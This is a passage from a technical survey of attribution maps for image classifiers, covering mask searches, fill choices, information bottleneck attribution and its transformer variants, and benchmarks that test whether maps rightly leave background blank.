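The method also marked some background for AlexNet but not for VGG19 or ResNet18. Du and colleagues suggest this is because AlexNet has fewer feature maps to build the mask from and learns simpler features. But AlexNet may need more of the scene, which is how Dabkowski and Gal explain the larger masks they found for it, and in that case the background belongs in the map. Swapping the background and measuring the change in AlexNet's prediction would help decide between these explanations.

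### Spatial attention noise masks

Instead of explaining an existing classifier, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a new one that can work from a masked image. A first network draws the mask, and random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image replaces whatever the mask hides. A ResNet18 then classifies both the masked image and the original. The two networks learn together by minimising the sum of five losses:

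- the classification error on the masked image
- the classification error on the original image
- the difference between the ResNet18's internal features for the two images
- the roughness of the mask
- the distance between the mask's values and a target distribution in which most values are close to 0 or 1

Without the last loss, the mask keeps almost the whole image. Even with it, the average mask value on a sample of ImageNet images was about 0.5, so these masks are much larger than the regions other searches find.

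Formby and colleagues tested whether masking reduces reliance on the background by cutting out the objects in ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto scenes such as a desert, a beach or a city. They also used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify.

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet18 | New classifier, original image | New classifier, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
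| ImageNet | 70.22% | 69.76% | 68.02% |
| ImageNet with swapped backgrounds | 57.23% | 57.31% | 59.97% |
| ImageNet-A | 1.98% | 1.87% | 2.09% |

On images with swapped backgrounds, the masked predictions were 2.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network's. The new classifier gained almost nothing when it saw the same images without masks, so the improvement probably comes from hiding part of the background rather than from training with noise. But pasted objects often have unnatural edges, which could make them easier for the first network to find. On ImageNet-A, which has no pasted objects, the gain was only 0.11 points, or about eight images out of 7,500.

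Formby and colleagues state that their masks show features sufficient for the prediction, not everything that contributed to it. They also say the masks guarantee what information the classifier had. This guarantee is incomplete because the first network sees the whole image before it hides anything. If it learned to draw a bird-shaped mask, the outline could help reveal the class even if the visible pixels did not.

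### Overinterpretation

Most mask methods require the region to be smooth, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, allowed scattered pixels. For CIFAR-10, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, leaving the most important pixels until last. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they used gradients to mask many pixels at a time.

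On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 given only the last 5% of pixels, about 50 per image, was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for whole images. On average, it was also slightly more confident than on whole images. Four people shown similarly reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

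On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object and clustered along the image borders. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" they showed sky. New networks trained on only the selected pixels also did well, using 5% of each image for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet. However, the original network's choice of pixels may itself have helped reveal the class.

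These experiments show that the selected pixels were enough for the prediction when a plain fill replaced the rest of the image, but not that the network depended on those pixels when given the whole image. A network might recognise a pizza by its toppings and still predict "pizza" from the plate alone. The prediction may also depend on quirks of one network. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's selected pixels to another ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights, accuracy fell to 25.8%.

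The border result also depends partly on the search. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based search used for ImageNet found pixels mainly near the edges, while the slower search generally did not. For one network, the slower search selected many pixels along the bottom border, but Carter and colleagues traced this to the way it broke ties. They point out that all these sets are sufficient. But if two searches find different sufficient sets for the same network, neither set can fully describe what the network uses.

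It is also unclear whether a small sufficient set is a warning sign. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet for all 15 of their networks. The two studies used different datasets and defined a sufficient set differently. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the label stay the same.

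### What smoothness hides

A smooth mask can't select scattered pixels, so its maps look more sensible whether or not the network relies on sensible evidence. Fong and Vedaldi defend the constraint because an unconstrained search exploits weaknesses in the network. One of their masks added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another drew sharp patterns in the sky instead of hiding a pole as intended. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that makes almost invisible changes to a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the network from recognising the cat. *CVPR 2019 Wagner Supplement* (2019) reports that a search without any defence can always produce an explanation by creating false evidence. Images like these almost never occur in normal use, so we learn little from them about how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

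Carter and colleagues worry, conversely, that if a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a method that prefers regions that make sense to people will make the network look more trustworthy than it is.

A smooth mask tests whether the selected region is sufficient for the prediction, because the network classifies that region with the rest of the image replaced by the fill. But the region's compact shape comes partly from the smoothness constraint, so the shape is weak evidence that the network recognises objects as people do. If the selected region stays in the same place when the search is repeated with finer masks, the constraint probably didn't create it.

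Smoothness favours compact evidence, which isn't always a whole object. At 5% of the image, Fong and colleagues' masks often showed only a distinctive part, such as an elephant's tusk, and the rest of the object appeared as the area grew. Background cues often lie in thin strips or scattered patches, and a smooth mask can select them only by also including the pixels in between, which enlarges the region. A search for the smallest smooth region is therefore likely to drop background that the network uses.

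### What to put in the hole

Every mask method needs something to put in place of the hidden pixels, and no choice is neutral.

| Fill | Evidence it can add | Evidence it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another plain colour | Sharp edges, or a colour that suggests a class | The outline of whatever it covers |
| Blur | Usually less than the others, because it creates few sharp edges | Broad colours and shapes, such as sea and sky |
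| Noise | Texture and strong contrasts | Overall brightness and contrast, if the noise matches the image |
| Generated content | Features of another class, or flaws in the generated image | Any background that the generator doesn't change |

The simplest way to fill the hidden pixels is with a plain colour, but Dabkowski and Gal note that a green patch can look like grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear on grass, such as "giraffe". Carter and colleagues set the hidden pixels to zero, which in their experiments meant the average colour instead of black. Kelly and Chockler point out that if the network still gives the original label when every pixel is filled, the smallest sufficient region is empty.

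Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because it is less likely to create false evidence. But blur doesn't work well on evidence that consists of large areas of colour, such as the seashores and mountains that Dabkowski and Gal give as examples. As with the insertion score, this matters most for background. Blur removes a boat's details but leaves a lake blue, so the smallest sufficient region may contain only the boat even if the network uses the lake. This makes objects look more important than their surroundings.

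Noise hides large areas of colour better, but it adds its own texture. Formby and colleagues match the noise to each image so that the masked version looks less unusual to the network. Researchers can also add noise to a network's internal layers instead of its input and measure in bits how much information gets through.

Using several fills makes it less likely that a mask will work with only one of them. Dabkowski and Gal train a separate network to draw the masks. They fill the removed region with a strongly blurred copy of the image half the time, and with a random colour plus noise otherwise. Fong and Vedaldi optimised their masks with blur, then tested simplified versions on 5,000 ImageNet images with all three of their fills. The class probability dropped quickly with each fill, so the deletion masks did not work only with blur. This result doesn't rule out the possibility that, with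 preservation masks, the fill leaves useful background in place.

Generated content can make the altered image look more natural. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) train a generator to turn images of one class into images of another while changing as little else as possible. They keep a generated image only if the classifier assigns it to the new class, usually with at least 80% confidence. They then look for the smallest region of the original that, when copied into the generated image, switches the prediction back to the original class.

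Both pictures should have the same lighting and background, so these don't appear in the map unless the generator changes them. But this tests only the difference between two classes. A generator that turns cows into horses would probably leave the grass unchanged, so the map would omit the grass even if the classifier had used it to rule out "car". Covering every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take almost 500,000 generators. Eckstein and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, artificial images and biological images, all with far fewer classes.

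## Adding noise to find what the network can do without

Hiding pixels in an image can mislead the network, whatever replaces them. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA), a method by Schulz and colleagues, leaves the image unchanged. It instead replaces as much of a layer inside the network with random noise as it can while keeping the prediction. The attribution map shows how many bits of information each region still passes on.

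### From an activation to a number of bits

Let R be one activation in the chosen layer. Schulz and colleagues estimate its mean μ and standard deviation σ from many images, then draw noise ε from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The rest of the network receives

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

in place of R. The mask value λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at 0 only noise gets through. The network's weights stay the same.

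Mutual information measures how much Z reveals about R. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If λ is 0, Z reveals nothing about R, so the mutual information is zero.

An exact calculation would require the distribution of Z over all possible images. Schulz and colleagues substitute a simpler distribution, Q, in which every activation is independent and normal with its own μ and σ. They measure how far the distribution of Z for the given image is from Q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The average of this divergence over images equals the mutual information plus the divergence between Z's true overall distribution and Q. The second term is never negative, so the average can overestimate the information but not underestimate it. One reason it overestimates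 is that different activations often carry the same information, which the sum counts more than once.

For one activation that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the divergence in bits is

[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r²)/2 − ½] / ln 2.

With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, the terms in the square brackets add up to 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.818, and dividing by ln 2 gives about 1.18 bits.

| Mask value λ | Activation at its mean | Activation two standard deviations above its mean |
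|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.10 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |

Sarpong and Commey describe the noise level as the attribution, but the map shows bits of information, which depend on both the noise level and how unusual the activation is. A plain stretch of sky with typical activations can therefore score lower than a boat even if the mask is the same for both. The score measures how much information passes through, not how strongly it affects the output, and it can't be negative.

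### Finding the mask

IBA chooses the mask values for an image by minimising

cross-entropy + β · information.

The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, so it is close to zero when the network is confident in that class. The information is the sum of the divergences over all k activations in the layer, and β is its weight in the loss. The layer Schulz and colleagues use in ResNet50 has about 400,000 activations, so they choose β in relation to k. At their preferred setting, β = 10/k, the penalty is ten times the average information per activation.

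The procedure is short:

1. Set every λ to about 0.993, so that almost everything passes.
2. Make ten copies of the image's activations and add different noise to each.
3. Compute the average loss and adjust the mask to lower it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten adjustments.
5. Add up the bits over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

A map therefore takes 100 noisy evaluations, and repeating the procedure can give a slightly different map because the noise is random.

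The size of the penalty on information matters a great deal. At 100/k, the masked ResNet50 classified only 42.7% of images correctly, because the mask had started to discard evidence for the right class. At 1,000/k, noise replaced everything and the map was uniform.

Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask during the optimisation. Without blurring, the mask develops a grid pattern because some layers skip positions. They treat the grid as overfitting, but it is partly accurate, since the skipped positions have no effect. Blurring makes the map more readable, but the map can then mark positions that have no effect.

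Choosing a layer involves a compromise. Late layers have few positions, so their maps are coarse. In early layers, the normal distribution is a poor substitute for the true one and the information measure is too high. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect on a photograph of a broom. As the bottleneck moved towards the input of VGG16, the broom faded from the map while a trash can and other irrelevant areas gained information.

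Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, found the same dependence on depth with content designed to be irrelevant. They placed two patches on an image of random noise and optimised one to raise the score of class A. They optimised the other to raise class B's score while leaving A's unchanged whether or not the first patch was present. In explanations of class A, IBA gave the second patch little attribution when the bottleneck was in a deep layer and more when it was in an earlier one.

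### What a score of zero guarantees

If a region scores zero, the network doesn't need information from that part of the layer to make the prediction, because the score is an upper bound on how much information passes through. However, Schulz and colleagues note, "Information from this area might still be used when no noise is added." The guarantee therefore concerns information sufficient for the prediction, which may not be everything the network uses. They also warn that IBA may discard evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class.

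The loss can easily remove background that the network uses. In the example of two dogs on grass, the grass raised the probability of "dog" from 0.98 to 0.99, which lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.01. At β = 10/k, the mask therefore keeps the grass only if it adds less than 0.001 to the average information per activation. The finished masks for ResNet50 let through about a hundred times that much on average, so the grass would have to add very little information to stay in the map.

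#### Scores near zero

Schulz and colleagues sometimes extend the guarantee to regions that score close to zero, which doesn't follow from the bound. Choosing one of 1,000 classes takes at most about 10 bits. If half of a 224 by 224 pixel image scores only 0.01 bits per pixel, the total is about 250 bits. Most of this information may be irrelevant to the class or counted several times, but the bound doesn't rule out that this information decides the prediction. The mask values also come from a sigmoid function, so they approach zero without reaching it, and the optimisation only approximates the limit where the exact guarantee applies.

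#### Keeping the prediction or improving it

The guarantee also requires the masked network to predict the target class, and IBA often makes it do so even when the original network was wrong. At β = 10/k, ResNet50's accuracy rose from 76.0% without noise to 98.4% with it, so the masks must have corrected more than nine in ten of the original network's errors.

Schulz and colleagues say the improvement comes from removing evidence against the correct class. Such evidence is discriminative content because it lowers the output, but IBA replaces it with noise and leaves it out of the map. If the map for "dog" is blank over the cat in a picture of both animals, the network could have ignored the cat or treated it as evidence against "dog".

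The optimisation also favours a given class, so the pattern of noise may itself make the classifier more likely to predict that class. Schulz and colleagues trained a second network to produce the masks from the classifier's activations, without giving it the class. With these masks, accuracy at the same β fell to 66.0%.

#### The noise

Replacing an activation with noise of the same mean and spread disturbs the network less than setting it to zero, but the noise still differs from real activations. It is independent at each activation, whereas real activations are correlated across neighbouring positions and channels. Each block of ResNet50 also ends in a ReLU, so its output is never negative, but normally distributed noise can be. Blending also reduces the spread, so Z has half the variance of R if λ is 0.5 for every image. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that Z and R generally differ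 in mean and variance.

A region might therefore be unnecessary when it is replaced with this noise but necessary when it is replaced with something else. The noise could also make the object harder to recognise, which would make some of the background seem more necessary than it is.

#### Receptive fields

A position in a layer also responds to a larger area of the image than it represents in the map. The layer that Schulz and colleagues use in ResNet50 has 28 by 28 positions, each representing 8 by 8 pixels. But because of the filters and pooling in earlier layers, an area of 91 by 91 pixels, called the receptive field, can influence each position's activations. Positions over a boat's hull can therefore carry information about water about 40 pixels away.

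If IBA keeps those positions and replaces the ones over the water with noise, the water appears blank in the map even though the network still receives information about it. The guarantee therefore applies to the activations at a position but not to the pixels underneath.

### Results on ImageNet

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with established methods on the bounding-box share and on a degradation test. The test divides the image into tiles and replaces them with a constant, once starting with the highest-scored tiles and once with the lowest. The score is the area between the two curves of class probability, so a map does well if the probability falls much faster when the highest-scored tiles are replaced first.

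| Test | Best other method | IBA, mask optimised for each image | IBA, mask from a second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding-box share, ResNet50 | 0.468 | 0.620 | 0.484 |
| Bounding-box share, VGG16 | 0.441 | 0.593 | 0.437 |
| Degradation, ResNet50, 8 by 8 tiles | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| Degradation, ResNet50, 14 by 14 tiles | 0.577 | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Degradation, VGG16, 8 by 8 tiles | 0.555 | 0.582 | 0.490 |
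| Degradation, VGG16, 14 by 14 tiles | 0.576 | 0.585 | 0.536 |

IBA's large lead is in the bounding-box share, which rises when a map leaves out background, even background the network uses. IBA's penalty on information pushes it to leave out such background. On the degradation test, which measures the network's response, IBA was only slightly ahead of Guided Grad-CAM in three cases and slightly behind in the fourth.

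Even that small lead is uncertain, because Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation score but ran the other methods with their original authors' settings. The results are evidence that IBA finds important regions about as well as the best alternative, but much weaker evidence that the background it removes had no effect.

IBA passes a basic check that Guided Backpropagation fails. When Schulz and colleagues randomised the last layer, the structural similarity between the old and new maps, which is 1 for identical images, fell by around 0.4.

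### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid both coarse maps and wide receptive fields by placing the bottleneck on the image itself. Pixels are far from normally distributed, so their method, InputIBA, uses a deep layer as a guide:

1. Run IBA at a deep layer to find which activations the prediction needs.
2. Search for a mask on the pixels that, after noise replaces the rest of the image, produces similar activations at that layer. A second network helps by learning to tell the two sets of activations apart.
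3. Use this first pixel mask to set the price of information for each pixel, then optimise a final pixel mask with the IBA loss.

The final mask is the attribution map. On VGG16 it takes 24 seconds per image.

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula that assigns a penalty of zero bits to any pixel the first mask keeps completely, however much of it the final mask lets through. A pixel that the first mask removes gets the same penalty as in ordinary IBA. A penalty of zero therefore no longer means that no information passed, and the original guarantee doesn't carry over. The final map also depends on the first step, so background that IBA discards at the deep layer still has a high penalty at the pixels.

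InputIBA had the best insertion and deletion results of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet. It also scored 0.476 on a refined bounding-box measure, compared with 0.356 for IBA. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.421 on the same measure, although its maps barely depend on the class. When they removed high-scored pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than InputIBA. Smoothing the InputIBA maps removed the difference, so their fine detail gave no advantage on that test.

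In *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, Chen, Li and colleagues add noise to pixels without assuming that the pixel values follow a normal distribution. They first optimise the noise level of each pixel value so that the classifier keeps its prediction. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, then estimates the information that remains. Adding up half the model's error in recovering the values from their noisy versions, over a range of signal strengths, gives the mutual information.

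Restoring less than 3% of an image's pixel values to a background of noise was enough to reach the required confidence, while the other methods needed at least 13%. But the method also used noise as the replacement when optimising its map, which gives it an advantage on this test. Carter and colleagues found that such small sets can also consist of pixels that mean little to people.

### Chest X-rays and CT scans

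In medicine, a map that shows only enough evidence for a diagnosis can leave out other signs of disease. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, reverse the IBA objective to find more of these signs. Their Inverse IBA searches for the least information whose removal makes the prediction fail, much like the deletion version of a mask search. On one X-ray, IBA marked two of the lung regions that had the highest severity score, while Inverse IBA marked all of them and one region with a mild score.

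They also combined bottlenecks at three depths and kept only the areas that all three marked. On a set of X-rays with eight conditions, the overlap between the maps and the experts' boxes (intersection over union) was 0.189 for the combination, 0.114 for IBA and 0.088 for Inverse IBA. The extra regions in the Inverse IBA maps may still be right, because if the classifier uses signs outside the experts' boxes, a map of everything it uses should overlap less with them.

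In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) asked four physicians to compare IBA with Grad-CAM on 30 CT scans from a COVID-19 dataset. The physicians preferred IBA in most cases and judged that it usually located the disease well. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that IBA tends to mark too little of the relevant area, as one would expect from a method that minimises information.

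The comparison shows which maps looked better to physicians, but not which ones described the classifier. The classifier was 73.87% accurate. Labelling every scan as infected would have been about 77% accurate, because most of the patients had COVID-19. Demir and colleagues also removed everything outside the lungs from both kinds of map, so the maps could not have shown whether the classifier relied on the edge of the scan or the patient's position.

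### Versions for transformers

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to apply IBA to a transformer, the language model BERT. On film reviews, deleting the 11% of words and word parts ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.229 with IBA and by 0.090 with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients did slightly better on news articles.

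Choosing a layer is harder in vision transformers. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, found that the layer that gave the best map varied from image to image, and no layer was best overall. For one photograph, a bottleneck in an early layer highlighted a barrel, while bottlenecks in later layers highlighted different parts of some wheels.

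CoIBA inserts bottlenecks into several successive layers and uses the same mask in all of them. Each image patch has one mask value, which applies to every channel. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the bottlenecks run from layer 4 to layer 12. If a patch's value is zero, noise replaces its activations at all these layers, which also blocks any information that attention brings back to that position.

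CoIBA penalizes only the information that passes the first bottleneck. Hong and colleagues justify this by arguing that the information shared between successive noisy layers can only shrink. That isn't true in general, because each layer adds fresh noise that the next one may pass on. But no later layer can contain more information about the original activations than the first bottleneck let through, and this weaker claim is enough to justify the penalty.

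On ViT-B, CoIBA raised the insertion score from IBA's 59.1 to 62.6 and lowered the deletion score from 17.2 to 13.0, on a scale of 0 to 100. It also did better than IBA on the other nine transformers in that comparison and outperformed every other method compared on FunnyBirds, a benchmark with known ground truth.

CoIBA guarantees that the activations it discards are unnecessary in every layer with a bottleneck. This guarantee doesn't extend to the pixels of a patch, because attention in ViT-B moves information between patches before the first bottleneck. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead trains a vision transformer with bottlenecks on the information that attention moves. Limiting this exchange should make it easier to trace evidence to a particular patch, but the method produces a new model rather than explaining an existing one.

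Models that match images with text need a different target, because there may be no class label. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapts the bottleneck to CLIP by keeping the image information that helps predict the text. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, point out that this goes wrong when the caption doesn't match the picture. The objective still rewards any statistical link between the two, so the method marks part of the image even though the caption describes none of it.

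Their remedy estimates how reliable each pair is and gives unreliable pairs less influence on the mask. It also learns the noise strength for each image, so it no longer matches the noise to the activations' usual mean and spread. In their examples, the maps for completely mismatched pairs become nearly blank. A person would expect this, but CLIP still computes a similarity score for a mismatched pair, and some pixels raise or lower that score, so a map meant to describe the model should include them.

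## Testing whether a map leaves out the right background

A blank area in an attribution map is correct if the content there had no effect on the classifier's output. Most published scores measure other things, such as how well the map fits the object's outline or how usefully it ranks the pixels. Benchmarks with planted content test this more closely, because the experimenter determines part of the correct map. The most direct test is to change only the blank area and measure whether the class score changes.

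### Boxes and outlines

Localisation scores, which compare a map with a box or outline that people have drawn around the object, are still standard. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares 15 attribution methods using three such scores, including the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scored pixel falls inside the outline. The paper says a good map should put its weight on the object "rather than background artifacts", which treats any attribution to the background as an error. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) runs 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 photographs, and includes agreement with outlines among its criteria. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) reports the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the outline.

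Like the bounding-box share, this fraction penalises a map for showing context that the network used. Suppose a network gets 70% of its "boat" score from the boat and 30% from the water. A map that shows this split gets a fraction of 0.7, and a map that erases the water gets 1. The second map would be right for a network that ignores water, but it gets 1 for this network too.

Boxes also include background. Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021), in *A Novel Visual Interpretability for Deep Neural Networks by Optimizing Activation Maps*, consider them unsuitable for the pointing game because a pixel inside the box may have nothing to do with the object. They use outlines instead, which mark the object's edges more precisely but still don't show what the network used.

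Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give an example in which scoring a map against the object's outline is completely misleading. If every X-ray with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom, a classifier will learn to look for the cross. A map that marks only the cross is then correct, but it would score zero against an outline of the tumour, and a doctor would probably call it bad.

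Agreement between several attribution methods doesn't prove that a map leaves out the right background either. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) trains classifiers so that their attributions fall on the object, then checks the result with attribution methods not used in training. The maps from those methods also moved towards the object, but the paper says such agreement "alone still does not prove causal reliance".

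### Insertion and deletion

The insertion and deletion scores at least depend on the network's response, but they use only the order of the pixels, so they can't detect whether a map leaves an area blank. A map that assigns zero to the whole background does exactly as well as one that assigns it small positive values in the same order.

They also barely reflect background that helps only a little. In the earlier example of two dogs on grass, the probability of "dog" is 0.98 once both dogs are visible and 0.99 for the whole image. If the probability stays between those values, the order of the remaining 80% of the pixels can change the insertion score by at most 0.008.

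A second difficulty is that half-erased photographs are unlike anything in the network's training data. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, point out that accuracy may therefore fall because the image is unusual rather than because important pixels are missing.

Methods that optimise for one of these scores do well on it. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on 5,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3. The two mask searches in the table look for a small region whose removal lowers the class score, which is nearly the same as the deletion test.

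| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 17.92% | 66.04% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 12.70% | 49.21% |
| Qi and colleagues' mask | 8.76% | 57.25% |

Both masks score better than Grad-CAM on deletion and worse on insertion. In a larger comparison, Grad-CAM also scored well on insertion, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the regions it highlights.

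Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, go further and train a second network to produce maps with the best possible insertion and deletion scores. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. On a standard vision transformer, the trained network's deletion score of 0.138 was slightly better than the best competitor's 0.142, but its insertion score of 0.611 was worse than that competitor's 0.638. Three extra optimisation steps on each test image improved its deletion score to 0.122 and its insertion score to 0.649, both better than the competitor's.

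In Schinagl and colleagues' examples, those extra steps also faded the background. The network may have ignored the background, or the optimisation may have removed it because doing so had little effect, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are only proxies and depend on what replaces the missing pixels. They also had to optimise over blocks of the image, because a search over single pixels could use fine patterns that disrupt the particular network. A map could therefore score better because the search exploited the network's weaknesses.

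Some related scores are even easier to satisfy. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map that is 1 at every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map that was 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, it did about as well as real attribution methods, presumably because a photograph at half strength is still easy to recognise. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers satellite and aerial images, reports that random maps beat every attribution method on one of the scores for two of the three datasets.

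Domeniconi and colleagues had better results with ROAD, which gave their meaningless maps low scores. ROAD replaces pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings, once starting from the highest-scored pixels and once from the lowest-scored, and compares the network's confidence in the two cases. But its result, too, depends only on the order in which the map ranks the pixels.

### A catamaran and a pirate

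During a deletion test, the probability of the class being tested can change because of a rival class. In one photograph shown by Zhang and colleagues, DenseNet201 gives "catamaran" a probability of 0.521 and "pirate" 0.068. When they gradually removed the pirate, the probability of "catamaran" changed significantly, although they consider the pirate irrelevant to that class.

Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a fall in one class's score raises the probability of all the others. Suppose removing the pirate brought the probability of "pirate" to zero and left the other classes' scores unchanged. "Catamaran" would then rise to 0.521/(1 − 0.068), or 0.559. A bigger rise, or a fall, would mean the removal had affected other classes' scores too, perhaps because of the pixels that replaced the pirate.

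Whether the pirate belongs in the map depends on which output the map explains. If the map explains the probability of "catamaran", the pirate is evidence against that class and should have a negative value. If it explains the "catamaran" score before softmax, and removing the pirate doesn't change that score, the pirate should be blank. An evaluator who makes the map from one output and tests it with the other can count a correct blank as a mistake.

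One way around this is to subtract the average class score from the target's score. This cancels any shift that all the classes share, and a single rival among 1,000 classes barely changes the average.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unnatural images is to train the network on them. The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, deletes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. Shah and colleagues used a variant called DiffROAR to compare pixels with large and small gradients. DiffROAR is the accuracy after retraining on the top k% of pixels minus the accuracy after retraining on the bottom k%. A random ranking gives zero on average.

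The negative results for standard ResNets also held for other architectures. At k = 20%, DiffROAR for plain gradients was about −5 points with DenseNet121, 2 with Inception V3 and 1 with VGG11. It was about 15 points with adversarially trained versions. The researchers kept the retraining step because results without it varied from one architecture to another.

Retraining can mislead when testing blank backgrounds, because the new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. Suppose airplanes usually appear against sky, but a network recognises them by their shape alone. A correct map leaves the sky blank. A network retrained on the lowest-scored pixels would receive mostly sky, learn to associate it with "airplane" and do well. The map's DiffROAR would fall because the sky helps predict the label, even though the original network didn't use it.

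In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, AlexNet classified images with blacked-out objects nearly four times as accurately after training on such images as after training on whole photographs.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR assumes the retrained network learns the same features as the original. They also note that the test can't work if every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, because any single feature then reveals the label and every ranking gives the same accuracy.

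### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim avoid retraining after removal by controlling what information the networks need for their tasks. For their benchmark, BAM, they pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each pairing has 1,000 images. They trained one ResNet50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

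| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each network does slightly better without the content the other needs. A faithful method should therefore give the object much more attribution in the object network's map than in the scene network's map of the same picture. Of the methods that produce maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference.

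Yang and Kim also varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points when dogs appeared in one to six classes, but changed it by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog fell roughly as the dog's effect on accuracy did. The other methods' maps changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation traced the dog's edges throughout.

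#### A dog that leaves the scores unchanged

In the BAM test most relevant to blank areas, Yang and Kim add a dog to a scene without one and adjust the dog's pixels until all the class scores are almost the same as before. In one example, the score vector moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with its length of 31.9, and the dog remained clearly visible. They then check whether the average attribution in the dog's region has changed by more than 10%.

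Only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM mostly passed. Most of the other methods gave the region much more attribution in over 80% of the images. Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly highlighted the dog. Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying a map by the image partly causes this, since any strongly visible object then appears in the map.

The test has two weaknesses. First, equal scores show that the dog has the same effect as the scenery it covers, but that effect may not be zero. If the scenery raised the "bedroom" score by 2, the dog must also raise it by about 2, and a faithful map should mark the dog. Second, Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so a dog whose pixels raise and lower the score by equal amounts would seem to gain attribution even if the map correctly showed both effects. The 80% figure is good evidence that these maps mislead people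 about the dog as a whole, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about its individual pixels.

### Digits and shapes with a known position

In BlockMNIST, gradient maps marked both the digit that determined the label and a square pattern unrelated to it. Shah and colleagues found the same fault in five other methods: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules. For some images, LRP marked only the pattern. Adversarial training fixed this fault for every method except LRP on a ResNet18.

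The result for occlusion is surprising because occlusion measures the network's response directly, by covering one small square of the image at a time and recording how the output changes. If covering part of the pattern changed the output, the network responded to the pattern. Shah and colleagues had concluded that the predictions rested on the digit alone, partly because blacking out the whole pattern left nearly every predicted label the same. But the class score can change a lot without changing the label, and covering only part of the pattern may also leave lines that look a little like a digit. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores something.

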